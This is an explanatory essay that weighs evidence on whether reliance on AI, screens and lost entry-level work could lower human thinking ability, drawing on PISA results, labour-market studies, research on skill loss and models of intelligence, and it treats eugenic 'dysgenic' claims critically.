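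Even the recent fall in reading began to show before ChatGPT existed. Another international survey, PIRLS, tested the reading of 9- and 10-year-olds in 2016 and 2021, and many of those children were old enough for PISA a few years later. Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, reports that most of the falls in PISA followed earlier falls in PIRLS. The children who took PIRLS in 2021 were already having trouble with reading.

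The differences between countries don't suggest that AI caused the decline either. In nine places with comparable scores, more than 40 percent of students used AI at least weekly to draft their written assignments. Average reading scores rose after 2022 in five of them (the Philippines, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Saudi Arabia). In the other four (Macao, Singapore, Mongolia and the Ukrainian regions that took part), they fell by 4 to 9 points, less than the average OECD fall. Scores fell by 13 points in Japan, where almost 40 percent of students never or almost never use AI for schoolwork, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). Several of the countries that improved started from low scores and may have been catching up for other reasons, which could hide some harm from AI.

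Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among the most advantaged students and by only 4 among the most disadvantaged. Advantaged students also use AI more often, so this result fits better with AI as a cause. But they may differ in other ways that affect scores, such as how much reading for pleasure they have given up. Schleicher reports that advantaged students also had the largest falls from 2018 to 2025, though this doesn't show how much of their loss came before ChatGPT.

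#### Attention, effort and the pandemic

From 2018 to 2022, students' success rates fell most on questions with long texts and on those that asked them to evaluate or combine information. They fell least on questions that only required finding a single fact. By 2025 the declines were more even across types of question, but students still had particular trouble with long texts. We would expect this pattern if students had less practice with books, and their enjoyment of reading had already declined between 2009 and 2018.

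In most countries, students also reported putting less effort into the test than students had in 2018 or 2022. On a set of simple sentences used to measure reading speed and accuracy, the share of students who answered quickly and wrongly rose from almost 7 percent in 2018 to 11 percent in 2025. Scores fell more in the later parts of the reading test than in the earlier ones. Some of the decline may therefore reflect impatience with the test. But if that were the whole explanation, science scores should have fallen as much as reading scores, and they did not.

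School closures during the pandemic don't explain the differences between countries very well. Sweden kept its schools open in the first months, but its reading scores fell 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica closed its schools for about 20 weeks in the same months, but its scores didn't change significantly. The OECD thinks later absences may have mattered more. The share of fourth-graders who missed school at least once every two weeks rose from 10.7 percent in 2019 to 14.8 percent in 2023. Teachers also reported spending 16 percent of class time keeping order in 2024, up from 13 percent in 2018. Changes in the mix of students, including migration, don't explain the overall decline.

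The OECD concludes that many small causes probably combined to lower scores. This explanation is plausible but hard to disprove, since nearly everything in students' lives changed a little between 2015 and 2025.

### Screens and the Senate testimony

Screens are the most popular explanation. In January 2026 Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist and educator, told a US Senate committee that "our kids are less cognitively capable than we were at their age". FOX 13's *Doctors warn Senate that Gen Z cognitively underperformed previous generation* reported that witnesses described Generation Z, born from about the late 1990s, as the first generation to do worse than the one before. Stilwell's *No, kids are not getting dumber* (2026) rejected the claim.

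The "first generation" part is wrong for Norway, where scores began to fall among men born after 1975. It also goes beyond the evidence for other countries, where some abilities have declined and others have improved. Horvath's *Written Testimony* lists attention among the abilities that have declined. But one of the papers cited as evidence of falling performance, a 2024 meta-analysis on attention by Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig, has "better test performance (1990–2021)" in its title.

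Horvath blames the spread of digital devices in classrooms. The main table in the testimony lists technology's effect on general learning as −0.13 standard deviations, based on 398 meta-analyses. The studies found an average gain of 0.29, but Horvath subtracted 0.42 from every result in the table, on the grounds that this is the average effect of ordinary classroom teaching. The negative figure therefore doesn't mean that students with the technology learned less than students without it. Before the subtraction, all eleven results were positive, including the result for giving each student a laptop (+0.12).

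Horvath explains the subtraction openly, and it is reasonable for judging whether a school could spend its money better, but it's a poor test of whether laptops do harm. If a study compares a class that has laptops with an ordinary class, the comparison already subtracts the effect of ordinary teaching, so subtracting it again counts it twice.

The testimony is stronger on reading. Across ten meta-analyses, people understood texts slightly less well on a screen than on paper, by 0.16 standard deviations, and Horvath subtracted nothing from that figure. But the figure is for how well people understand a text in front of them, so it doesn't show that years of reading on screens lower their ability to read.

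Horvath also argues that more computer use at school is associated with lower PISA scores at every level of use. But in the 2025 results, students who used devices for learning at school for up to five hours a day did better in science than those who used them for longer or not at all, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*. Horvath attributes similar patterns in earlier data to the switch from paper to computer tests, which put students who rarely used computers at a disadvantage. That might still be a factor, and non-users may also attend schools that have fewer devices or use them badly. Using devices for leisure at school for more than an hour a day was associated with lower scores.

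Changes in total screen time don't match the recent fall in reading either. Students spent slightly less time on devices in 2025 than in 2022, both in and out of school. But the share who spent more than an hour a day on social networks rose by almost six percentage points, so the kind of use may matter more than the total. Some effects of screens could also take years to appear.

Phone bans could provide a further test. Almost half of students in OECD countries now attend schools that ban phones on the premises, up from 34 percent in 2022. Hannon's *AI Use Contributes to Global Decline in Student Reading Skills, OECD Says* quotes Schleicher calling such bans "the only thing that works" against the decline. However, the OECD's own report found that countries where bans spread more between 2022 and 2025 didn't have better trends in reading or science, though students in schools with bans reported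 somewhat less distraction.

### Students who use AI

The OECD report doesn't attribute the fall in reading to AI, although Hannon's headline attributes part of it to AI. The report compares the science scores of students who use AI in different ways and warns that the differences don't necessarily show harm. The table shows the pattern across OECD countries. The two scores for drafting come from The Star and are adjusted for students' family background.

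| What students used AI for | How they did in science |
|---|---|
| Drafting texts for written assignments | Students who never or almost never did this averaged 509, and those who did it daily or almost daily averaged 481 |
| Summarizing assigned reading, or starting research on a new topic | Non-users did best. Among users, those who did this between once a month and twice a week did better than those who did it less often or daily |
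| "To help me learn" | Weekly users did about as well as non-users. Daily users, and those who did this twice a month or less, did worse |

The 28-point gap for drafting is again about 0.28 standard deviations. It is the result most consistent with the experiments in which AI did the practice for the learner. Students also spent 11 percent less time on homework in 2025 than in 2022, as we would expect if AI were doing some of it.

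But students chose whether to use AI, and those already struggling may have been more likely to use it. Family wealth doesn't explain the gap, because non-users tend to come from poorer families, which would normally lower their scores. Ability and motivation could, and PISA tests each student only once, so it can't show how the users were doing before they had a chatbot.

A good reason to suspect such differences is that students who had AI summarize a text only once or twice a year did worse than both non-users and students who did it weekly. Two summaries a year can't do much damage to anyone's knowledge of science, so something else about these students probably lowered their scores. The same could be true of some daily users.

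The pattern also varies between countries. In Canada, students who used AI at least weekly to draft assignments scored 29 points lower than other students, and in New Zealand they scored 36 points lower. But they scored 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 points higher in Macao. Teachers in Thailand and Macao may have students use AI in better ways, or stronger students there may have adopted it sooner.

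Some schools ask students to judge the quality of AI's answers. The Star reports that daily AI users who regularly did this in class scored 13 points higher than those who didn't. Such lessons may help, but advantaged students get more of them. Once the OECD accounted for the social background of students and schools, it found no link between these lessons and science scores on average across its member countries.

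The national averages give a rough idea of how much of the gap AI could have caused. According to Schleicher, students who don't use AI for summarizing, researching or drafting score about 20 points higher than those who do. Almost no students used chatbots in 2022. If half now used AI for one of these tasks, and each scored 20 points lower as a result, the average science score would have fallen by 10 points. It fell by 3, which could be due to chance. Improvements elsewhere, such as recovery from the pandemic, may have offset some of the harm, but it seems unlikely that AI caused the whole gap. An effect of a few points would be too small to detect this way.

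## What losing work to AI could do to thinking ability

Adults get much of their mental exercise at work, so AI could also affect their thinking by taking their jobs. People who lose a job might get out of practice. Young people who can't find a first job might never gain the expertise it would have given them. Students might put less effort into learning if they expect skilled work to pay less.

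### How many jobs AI has taken so far

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 101,743 cuts in the first half of 2026, about 23 percent of the total, according to Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026). They rarely mentioned it in the late summer and early fall, but then blamed it for 28 percent of November's 75,321 cuts, as Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71% e atingem maior nível* (2026) reports. Together, the first half of the year and November account for about 123,000 cuts blamed on AI. Overall, though, employers announced 41 percent fewer cuts from January to November than in the same months of 2025.

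The count could be too high, because companies choose which reason to give. In Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts As Layoffs Surge* (2026), the researcher Fabian Stephany suspects that some of them use AI as an excuse. The count could also be too low, because it leaves out workers whom companies would have hired without AI. The number is small relative to the US economy, which added 172,000 jobs in May.

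Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used payroll records covering millions of US workers through June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that employment of young workers had fallen by 11 percent since November 2022 in the more exposed occupations and risen by 10 percent in the others, so about half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

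Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. *Who Will Become the Next Senior* (2026) points out that conditions in exposed entry-level jobs began to worsen in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and that rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom probably contributed. Exposed jobs can also often be done from home. Lambert and Schindler, cited in *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026), found that the link between AI and the fall in junior hiring weakens after accounting for working from home.

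*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes work by Iscenko and Millet that raises another objection. They found that in occupations highly exposed to AI, job postings for junior and senior workers have fallen about equally since the spring of 2022. A general hiring slowdown can still look like a problem specific to young workers. When a company stops hiring, its youngest group shrinks because its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new graduates replace them.

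Other evidence points to AI. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment within companies that adopted AI, mainly because those companies hired fewer juniors. The gap in the payroll data also widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, which is hard to explain by a shock from 2022. AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some occupations, but the 19 percent gap doesn't measure how many jobs have been lost to it. The effect on older workers' employment looks small so far.

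### Adults who stop working

People without jobs tend to do worse on tests of thinking, but this doesn't show that losing a job harmed their thinking, because someone whose memory is failing is more likely to be laid off or to retire early. Researchers call this reverse causation, and studies of work and ability differ mainly in how well they account for it.

Edin and Gustavsson (2005), in *Time out of work and skill depreciation*, analyzed the scores of 622 Swedes who took equivalent tests of practical literacy in 1994 and 1998. The tasks included understanding a medicine label and following instructions for adjusting a bicycle. Among people with the same score in 1994, those who then spent more time out of work scored lower in 1998. A year without work would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 45th percentile. That estimate excludes the highest scorers, and the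 loss per month was about a fifth smaller when they were included.

Comparing people with equal starting scores accounts for the fact that weaker readers are more likely to lose their jobs. But some people's skills could already have been declining in 1994, and this could have led them to lose their jobs later. Edin and Gustavsson acknowledge that they would need a third test to rule this out. Only 73 people in their sample were out of work at the second test, and about one in ten of them had a long-term illness, which could itself have lowered their scores.

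*Skill Depreciation during Unemployment* (Cohen, Johnston and Lindner, 2023) used more data and found no loss. German workers took tests of mathematics, verbal fluency and memory within two months of becoming unemployed, then again over the next three years. The researchers compared each person's later scores with their earlier ones, and people who stayed unemployed with people who quickly found work. Both groups took the tests repeatedly, so improvement from practice can't explain why the scores of the unemployed held steady. About 700 people were still unemployed after six months, 300 after a year and 150 after three years.

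These tests were short, with only three mathematics questions, one of which 97 percent of people got right, and a memory test of ten words. People could lose some of their ability to work through a complicated document, which the Swedish test measured, and still do well on them. But a similar set of tests given to Americans aged 50 and over also showed no decline during unemployment. Those tests, at least, could detect some kinds of loss, because they did show a decline after retirement.

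#### Retirement

Rohwedder and Willis (2010), in *Mental Retirement*, compared people in their early sixties in the United States, England and continental Europe and concluded that early retirement substantially lowers cognitive ability. *Taking Early Retirement May Retire Memory, Too* raises the objection that failing memory might instead cause people to retire early. Rohwedder and Willis answer that most of the difference in retirement rates between countries comes from pension, tax and disability policies. A worker in a country with generous early pensions is likely to retire sooner whether or not their memory is failing.

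This solves one problem but leaves another, because countries with early pensions differ from others in many ways. If their older citizens also had less schooling, they would score lower even if retirement did them no harm. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by using American data on the same people over time, but some of those people may have retired because they noticed their memory getting worse.

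If retirement lowers thinking ability but unemployment doesn't, one reason may be that most unemployed people are looking for work and expect to find it. Rohwedder and Willis suggest that retirees' daily lives are less stimulating, and that people who expect to retire soon have less incentive to keep their minds active at work. Someone whose whole occupation disappears because of AI may be more like a retiree than an ordinary unemployed worker. But idleness may not affect a 35-year-old's memory the way it affects a 62-year-old's.

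#### Using skills while employed

Even people who keep their jobs may use their skills less. *Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) analyzed literacy and numeracy tests that 3,263 German adults took twice, three and a half years apart. Employed people who read and calculated more than the median showed no average decline at any age up to 65, while the skills of those below the median began to fall in their mid-thirties. The difference also appeared among white-collar workers, who improved after age 40 only if they used these skills a lot.

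The results depend on a statistical correction. Someone who has a lucky day on the first test will probably score lower on the second, even if their ability hasn't changed. People who read and calculate a lot tend to score high, so as a group they have had more luck than average and will seem to get worse. Without correcting for this, Hanushek and colleagues would have found that these people lost numeracy after 40. The correction is justified, but the raw scores don't support the conclusion without it.

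The researchers measured people's use of skills at the first test, so later changes in their scores can't have caused the differences in use. But people who read a lot may also be healthier or more curious, and those traits could protect their skills. Germans who drank more alcohol also kept their skills better, presumably because they also read and calculated more. The link with skill use held up when the researchers took drinking, exercise and health into account, which makes it more credible, though there could be other differences they didn't measure.

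Hanushek and colleagues also cite research on people in simple jobs. Those who repeatedly had to learn new tasks had faster mental processing and better working memory up to 17 years later. Working memory is a basic cognitive ability, so this finding is more relevant to intelligence than a loss of numeracy would be. However, managers may have given the new tasks to workers who were already sharper. If the new tasks caused the difference, AI could harm thinking ability without taking anyone's job. For example, a claims assessor who used to investigate cases might instead approve a program's decisions.

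### Young people who miss a first job

The evidence that losing work harms skills is stronger for people at the start of their careers. In *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience*, Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis studied Greek teachers, some of whom waited longer than others to be assigned to a school. The reasons were largely unrelated to ability, so lower skill is unlikely to explain the longer waits. Each extra year without formal employment lowered the test scores of a teacher's later students by 0.05 standard deviations, which is a small effect on each student but applies to many students.

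*The Effect of Labor Market Conditions at Entry on Workers’ Long-Term Skills* (Arellano-Bover, 2020) found that high unemployment in early adulthood lowered workers' numeracy decades later. The study compared workers aged 36 to 59 in 19 countries by the national unemployment rate when they were 18 to 25. Workers who had faced a rate one standard deviation higher scored 0.10 to 0.14 standard deviations lower in numeracy, equivalent to about 2 points on an IQ scale. The unemployment rate when they were 26 to 35 had no clear effect.

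Using national rates avoids reverse causation, since one 20-year-old's numeracy doesn't affect them. The result could still be wrong if something else happened to the same cohorts, such as cuts to school budgets in the years before a recession. Arellano-Bover's explanation is that young people learn a lot in their first jobs and that recessions push them toward smaller companies. In German data, young workers at large companies gained more skill than those at small ones. So AI could reduce what young people learn by making the best first jobs scarcer, even if nearly all of them find work.

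This may already be happening in South Korea. *Who Will Become the Next Senior* reports that leading technology companies there have stopped recruiting new software engineers in large groups and now hire people with experience, and that only 4.4 percent of the country's IT job postings were for entry-level positions. In the United States, workers with at least ten years' experience sent 30 percent of the applications for entry-level jobs in May 2026, according to *The Capability Transfer*.

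#### A model of how know-how gets passed on

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study what happens when automation changes who learns from whom. In the model, people start as novices and later become experts. Experts have tacit knowledge, meaning know-how they can't fully write down, such as a banker's sense that something in a company's accounts looks wrong. A novice learns this knowledge by doing routine tasks for one expert, and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert.

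Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices. If each expert needs two novices, the best 50 experts hire all of them, and the methods of the weaker 50 die out. If machines take over some routine tasks, so that each expert needs only 1.25 novices, the best 80 experts hire them instead, and many novices learn from someone mediocre. Every novice still has a job and a mentor, but the best methods spread more slowly.

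If each expert needs *n* novices, output in the model eventually grows by a factor of *n*^θ per generation of workers. The exponent θ lies between 0 and 1, and it is higher when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. Ide illustrates this with θ = 0.5 and automation that cuts *n* from 1.7 to 1.2, which gives the following results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novices per working expert | 1.7 | 1.2 |
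| Experts who train novices | Best 59% | Best 83% |
| Growth in output per generation | 30% | 10% |

Automation still makes everyone richer at first, because machines do the routine tasks better and more experts can find novices to work for them. If machines are twice as productive as novices, as in Ide's example, output immediately rises to 68 percent above what it would have been without the extra automation. But the advantage shrinks with each generation and is gone after about three. After four, output is 16 percent lower than it would have been. These numbers illustrate the model and aren't a forecast.

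Novices in the model would pay to work for a better expert, but they have no savings, and banks won't lend against know-how they can't inspect or repossess. Novices can offer only their labor, which automation makes less valuable.

Even after automation, each generation in Ide's example is more skilled than the last. Growth stops only if each expert then needs one novice or fewer. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about slower progress than about decline. AI could also speed up growth if it saves experts enough time to run more projects and the best of them take on more novices than before. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but notes that researchers haven't yet tracked where the displaced juniors went.

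In the basic model, novices can learn only by working for an expert. This seems too strict, since an AI that explained its reasoning well could teach some of the same judgment. But experienced colleagues do seem to help. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues in which younger software engineers who sat near senior ones got more feedback and later wrote better code. The most instructive junior work may also be the hardest to automate. In a survey for *Will AI Replace Juniors*, managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a junior was about half a point lower on a five-point scale when the task was complex.

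### Whether people would still bother to learn

If skilled work stops paying well, students have less reason to acquire skills, and parents have less reason to pay for their children's education. But when jobs are scarce, young people have usually responded by studying more. Arellano-Bover found that people who faced higher unemployment in their late teens and early twenties were more likely to complete a post-secondary education, since they gave up less by staying out of the job market. Conversely, research by David Atkin, which Arellano-Bover cites, found that more Mexican teenagers dropped out of school when new export factories offered them jobs.

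AI might not have the same effect as a recession. A recession makes jobs scarce for a few years, so students can still expect a degree to pay off afterward, but AI could make the degree itself less valuable. The effect depends largely on whose work AI replaces. In Ide's model, automating junior tasks makes expertise more valuable, so novices have more reason to learn, even though fewer of them can work for the best experts. If AI replaced the experts too, much of the financial reason to become one would disappear.

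More schooling may not make up for a bad start at work either. In Arellano-Bover's study, the cohorts that faced high unemployment got more education but still ended up with weaker skills. Most of the loss fell on people with less educated parents, who may have been less able to afford extra years of study. An extra year of school may also add less skill than it used to if students have AI do the coursework.

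### What people do with free time

People who no longer had to work could spend the time learning. They wouldn't need a job to practice reading or arithmetic. In the German study by Hanushek and colleagues, people who used these skills more at home also kept them better, but the link was only half as strong as it was for use at work. That may be because a job requires people to practice even when they would rather do something else.

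The unemployed Germans Cohen and colleagues followed suddenly had much more free time, and their scores held steady or rose slightly. This is the most encouraging evidence that people can manage without the mental exercise of a job, at least for a year or two. But they also became more depressed and lonely, by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, so most of them probably weren't spending the time on self-improvement. Scores fell among retirees, who have even more free time.

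What people do with the time also matters. *Taking Early Retirement May Retire Memory, Too* notes that research hasn't shown that crosswords and Sudoku improve thinking in everyday life, which fits the disappointing results of brain training. Reading and managing a household budget are closer to the skills that Hanushek and colleagues tested. Free time doesn't automatically lead young people to learn, either. The Chinese students who used AI saved time on homework, but their exam scores fell.

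## How a decline could pass from one generation to the next

Forgetting a skill doesn't change the genes people pass on. A decline reaches the next generation only if children grow up in conditions that teach them less, or if people with certain genes have a larger share of the children than before.

Every child starts with no learned skills, so a skill that one generation fails to teach can disappear within a lifetime. It can also come back quickly if someone or something can still teach it. When countries introduced mass schooling, they taught reading to millions of children whose parents couldn't read.

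### Parents, teachers and schools

Suppose a father has AI write his letters and explain his bills. Over the years he may use fewer unusual words when he talks to his daughter and stop noticing mistakes in her homework. If her teachers also grew up relying on AI, they may explain the homework less well. Her school might even stop teaching essay writing because AI can do it.

Each of these links has some evidence behind it, but none of that evidence concerns AI. *It Runs in the Family* (Wänström, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the test scores of more than 9,000 American children. At about age nine, children whose mothers had started their families ten years later scored about half a standard deviation higher in mathematics. Accounting for the mothers' own test scores reduced this difference by more than two-fifths. Mothers' ability therefore seems to matter, but the study can't show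 whether it works through upbringing or genes. Better parenting, more education and higher incomes could explain much of the rest.

The evidence on teachers is more direct. In the Greek study described earlier, students did slightly worse if their teacher had waited longer for a job, so the teachers' lost practice affected the next generation. The studies of longer compulsory schooling suggest that cutting a year of school would lower IQ by about two points. Losing entry-level jobs would remove another place where older people teach younger ones.

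AI could also weaken these links. A child whose parents never understood fractions can now ask a chatbot to explain them, so the benefit may be largest in families where parents are least able to help with schoolwork. That depends on whether the child asks for explanations or just answers.

Even a loss that passes to children need not keep growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that relying on AI lowers each generation's scores by 4 points, and that parents also pass on a quarter of their own loss to their children. The first generation would score 4 points lower than people did before AI, the second 5 points lower and the third 5.25. The loss would level off at about 5.3 points. For scores to fall generation after generation, the direct harm would have to keep increasing, or parents would have to pass on their entire loss.

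### How people multiply each other's gains and losses

Children also learn from classmates and friends, and adults learn from colleagues. The economist William Dickens and James Flynn, after whom the Flynn effect is named, built a model in which learning from one another makes small changes in ability much larger.

They wanted to explain a paradox. Identical twins who grow up in different homes have very similar IQs as adults, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen had concluded that genes explain about 75 percent of the differences in IQ between people. Yet scores had risen by 9 to 20 points in a generation, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause. By Jensen's method of calculation, the environment could explain the rise only if the average person's surroundings were better than those of 99.9 percent of the previous generation.

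Flynn and Dickens (2001), in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, reply that Jensen's method attributes to genes much of what environments cause. In their basketball example, a child who is slightly taller and quicker than average enjoys the game more, practices more, gets onto the school team and receives coaching. An identical twin raised apart will probably do the same, so a twin study will attribute the effects of that practice to genes. A child who is slightly better at schoolwork likewise reads more and gets into a more demanding class. Sauce and Matzel (2018), in *The Paradox of Intelligence*, also argue that intelligence can be both highly heritable and malleable, because standard estimates hide this kind of interplay between genes and environments.

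The model's other main idea is the social multiplier. When television made basketball more popular, more people played and the average player improved. Anyone who wanted to stand out then had to improve further, which raised the average again. Flynn and Dickens think the same thing happened with abstract reasoning, as employers, friends and families came to expect more of it.

The multiplier should work in reverse too. Suppose relying on AI directly lowers everyone's score by 2 points, and each person's score drops by another half point for every point that the average around them falls. The first fall of 2 points causes a further fall of 1 point, which causes another of 0.5, and so on. The total is 2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 4 points. The result depends heavily on how strongly people respond to those around them:

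| Further fall for each point that the average falls | Total fall from a direct loss of 2 points |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 |

These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how a modest loss of practice could produce a large decline within one generation. Flynn and Dickens calculated that plausible changes could account for a 20-point rise in that time. The multiplier would enlarge the benefits of good AI tutoring just as much as the harm from copied homework. A decline of this kind should also reverse if people stop relying on AI. In the model, the gains from enrichment programs fade after children leave, because their surroundings no longer support the higher level, and losses should fade in the same way.

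According to Wänström and colleagues, a meta-analysis of the Flynn effect found the social multiplier to be one of the two best-supported explanations. Critics have objected that Dickens and Flynn gave no evidence of a strong match between people's genes and their environments, or of one that grows with age. *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn* (2016) replies that genes explain more of the differences in IQ as people get older, as the model predicts. This fairly answers the objection about genes and environments, but it doesn't measure how much one person's score depends on other people's.

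Researchers could check for a social multiplier by giving unrestricted AI to half the students in some classes and to none in others, then testing only the students who never had it. If those students learned less in the classes where their classmates used AI, that would be evidence of the multiplier.

### Genetic selection

To predict how much selection will change a trait, animal breeders use the breeder's equation:

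response = heritability × selection differential

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that comes from genetic differences. The selection differential is the difference between the average for parents, counting each parent once per child, and the average for their whole generation. If the heritability of IQ is 0.5 and parents average 1 point below their generation, the next generation will average half a point lower than their parents' generation, provided the environment stays the same.

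Large changes therefore need very large differences in family size. For genes to lower IQ by 5 points in one generation, parents would have to average 10 points below their generation's mean. The lower-scoring half of a population averages about 12 points below the mean and the upper half about 12 points above it, so the lower half would need to have about 11 times as many children as the upper half.

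#### The Icelandic estimate

Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, measured genetic selection directly. They gave each person a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many gene variants associated with staying in education longer. Among 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975, women had an average of 2.84 children. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men.

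This was mainly because people with high scores started their families later. When the researchers excluded children born to mothers aged 21 or younger and fathers aged 22 or younger, the score no longer predicted how many children people had. Such selection should weaken in a country where few people become parents that young.

Kong and colleagues estimate that the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations a decade. Because the score explains only 3.74 percent of the differences in education, they think the full genetic component could be falling two to three times as fast. If genes explain 40 percent of the differences in education, the highest figure they mention, and the unmeasured variants affect family size in the same way, a rough calculation suggests the genetic change would lower education by about 0.02 standard deviations a decade. A change of that size on an IQ scale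 would be about 0.3 points.

At that rate, scores would take more than 150 years to fall 5 points. The Flynn effect raised scores about ten times as fast, and the later decline in Norway was about six times as fast. Environmental changes can easily hide a genetic trend this slow, as they did in Iceland. Kari Stefansson, who helped design the study, told reporters that education levels had been rising for decades despite the selection, according to ZME Science.

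There are good reasons to treat even the small estimate with caution:

- The score predicts education, which also depends on health and motivation. Icelanders with high scores smoked less and weighed less for their height.
- People with high scores live longer, so the oldest people in the sample had unusually high ones. This made the decline look steeper, at 0.018 standard deviations a decade across everyone born between 1910 and 1990. It was 0.012 among people born since 1940, few of whom had died.
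- Polygenic scores partly reflect upbringing. In a later study of Icelanders, Kong and other researchers found that gene variants parents had *not* passed on still helped to predict their children's education, presumably because those variants had affected how the parents raised them.

The Icelandic data also show a problem with applying the breeder's equation to schooling itself. Men with higher polygenic scores had fewer children, but after the researchers adjusted for the score, men with more education had slightly more children. An estimate based only on men's schooling would have got the direction of selection wrong.

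#### The "dysgenic" claim

Some writers call the supposed genetic decline "dysgenic". A central belief of the eugenics movement in the early twentieth century was that less intelligent people were harming the nation by having too many children, and supporters used this belief to justify forced sterilization. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, many of them poor, disabled or from ethnic minorities. Nazi Germany sterilized about 400,000.

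A forecast based on this claim also failed. In 1937 Raymond Cattell predicted that the intelligence of British children would fall by about a point a decade because less able parents had larger families. When he tested children in the same city 13 years after his first survey, the average had risen slightly. Richard Lynn, whose report of falling French scores turned out to depend on outdated questions, revived the claim in the 1990s. The recent declines don't support it either, since scores in Norway fell from older to younger brothers within the same families.

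AI could affect selection only by changing who has children, for example if some people came to prefer AI companions to partners. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks speculates about such effects in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?* (2024), including that brains might get smaller as computers take over tasks such as remembering. Such changes might happen over a very long time, but they can't explain a difference between today's students and their parents.

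### When reasoning and knowledge support each other

Three teams published mathematical models in 2026 in which reliance on AI can cause a lasting decline. The model by Jolakoski and colleagues has two human abilities, fluid intelligence (*X*) and crystallized intelligence (*Y*), on a scale like that of IQ. Without AI, they change each year as follows:

- change in *X* = 8.3692 − 0.2442*X* + 0.1248*Y*
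- change in *Y* = 2.1284 − 0.1551*Y* + 0.1606*X*

The first number in each equation raises the ability at a constant rate. The second makes the ability fade in proportion to its level. The third sets how much the other ability helps it, because knowledge makes it easier to reason and reasoning makes it easier to learn. The two abilities stop changing when *X* is 87.7 and *Y* is 104.5.

AI changes the coefficients, by an amount that depends on *R*, the ratio of machine capability to human capability. The model multiplies the largest possible effect by

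H(*R*) = *R*⁴ / (*R*⁴ + 1)

*H* is close to zero while AI is weak and rises steeply as AI approaches human level. Jolakoski and colleagues use benchmark scores to estimate *R* at 0.54 for a frontier model, which makes *H* about 0.08. *H* reaches 0.5 when AI matches people (*R* = 1) and 0.94 when AI is twice as capable.

Suppose AI can weaken the help that reasoning gives to learning by at most half. At *R* = 0.54 it cuts the coefficient 0.1606 by half of 8 percent, which is 4 percent, to 0.1542. To find where the abilities settle, both changes must equal zero. The equation for *X* then gives *X* = 34.27 + 0.511*Y*, and the one for *Y* gives *Y* = 13.72 + 0.994*X*. Solving the two together gives an *X* of about 84 and a *Y* of about 97. When AI matches people, the cut is 25 percent, and the same steps give much lower values:

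| Coefficient for the help that *X* gives *Y* | *X* (fluid) | *Y* (crystallized) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.7 | 104.5 |
| Cut by 4% | 83.9 | 97.1 |
| Cut by 25% | 68.5 | 66.9 |
| Raised by 4% | 91.8 | 112.6 |

A cut of only 4 percent lowers knowledge by more than 7 points because the abilities depend on each other. When people learn less, they reason less well, which makes them learn even less. This feedback resembles the social multiplier but operates within one person. The calculation holds H fixed, but in the full model H changes with people's abilities.

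Nobody has measured AI's effect on these coefficients, so the table doesn't predict what AI will do. Jolakoski and colleagues tried a range of positive and negative values. In the last row, AI helps people learn from their own reasoning, and both abilities rise. AI could also have a mix of harmful and helpful effects. In one set of examples, it made fluid reasoning fade faster but also made reasoning contribute more to learning. When that contribution grew only a little, both abilities fell. When it grew more, knowledge rose by 3.4 points while reasoning fell by 2.1, and when it grew more still, both rose.

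The size of the changes also depends on the coefficients without AI. Jolakoski and colleagues didn't estimate these from data either, but chose values that would produce a typical pattern of aging between 20 and 60. The 25 percent cut leaves average knowledge at a level that only about 1 or 2 percent of people fall below today. This is hard to believe and suggests the chosen values make the feedback too strong.

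A collapse, in which no stable level of knowledge remains, requires a more extreme assumption. When the researchers weakened only the help that reasoning gives to learning, collapse became possible only when the maximum reduction exceeded 123 percent of the original coefficient. With a reduction that large, sufficiently capable AI would make people with better reasoning learn less than others.

The model also describes only adults, so it could explain how a generation that relied on AI might end up less able, but not how the loss would pass to the next generation. To test the model, researchers would need to measure fluid and crystallized intelligence repeatedly over many years in people who use AI heavily and people who don't. If AI weakens the link between fluid and crystallized intelligence, heavy users who reason well should gain less knowledge than people who reason equally well but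 rarely use AI.

### The "enrichment paradox"

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how much of their work people delegate. With *C* for human capability and *D* for the share of work that people hand to AI, both between 0 and 1, their main equation is:

change in *C* = α(*C* + ε)(1 − *C*)(1 − *D*) − β*CD*

The term before the minus sign is learning, which slows when people do less of the work themselves, and the term after it is forgetting, which speeds up as they delegate more. In a second equation, people delegate more when AI is more capable than they are and when others delegate too. As people delegate, they lose capability, which gives them more reason to delegate.

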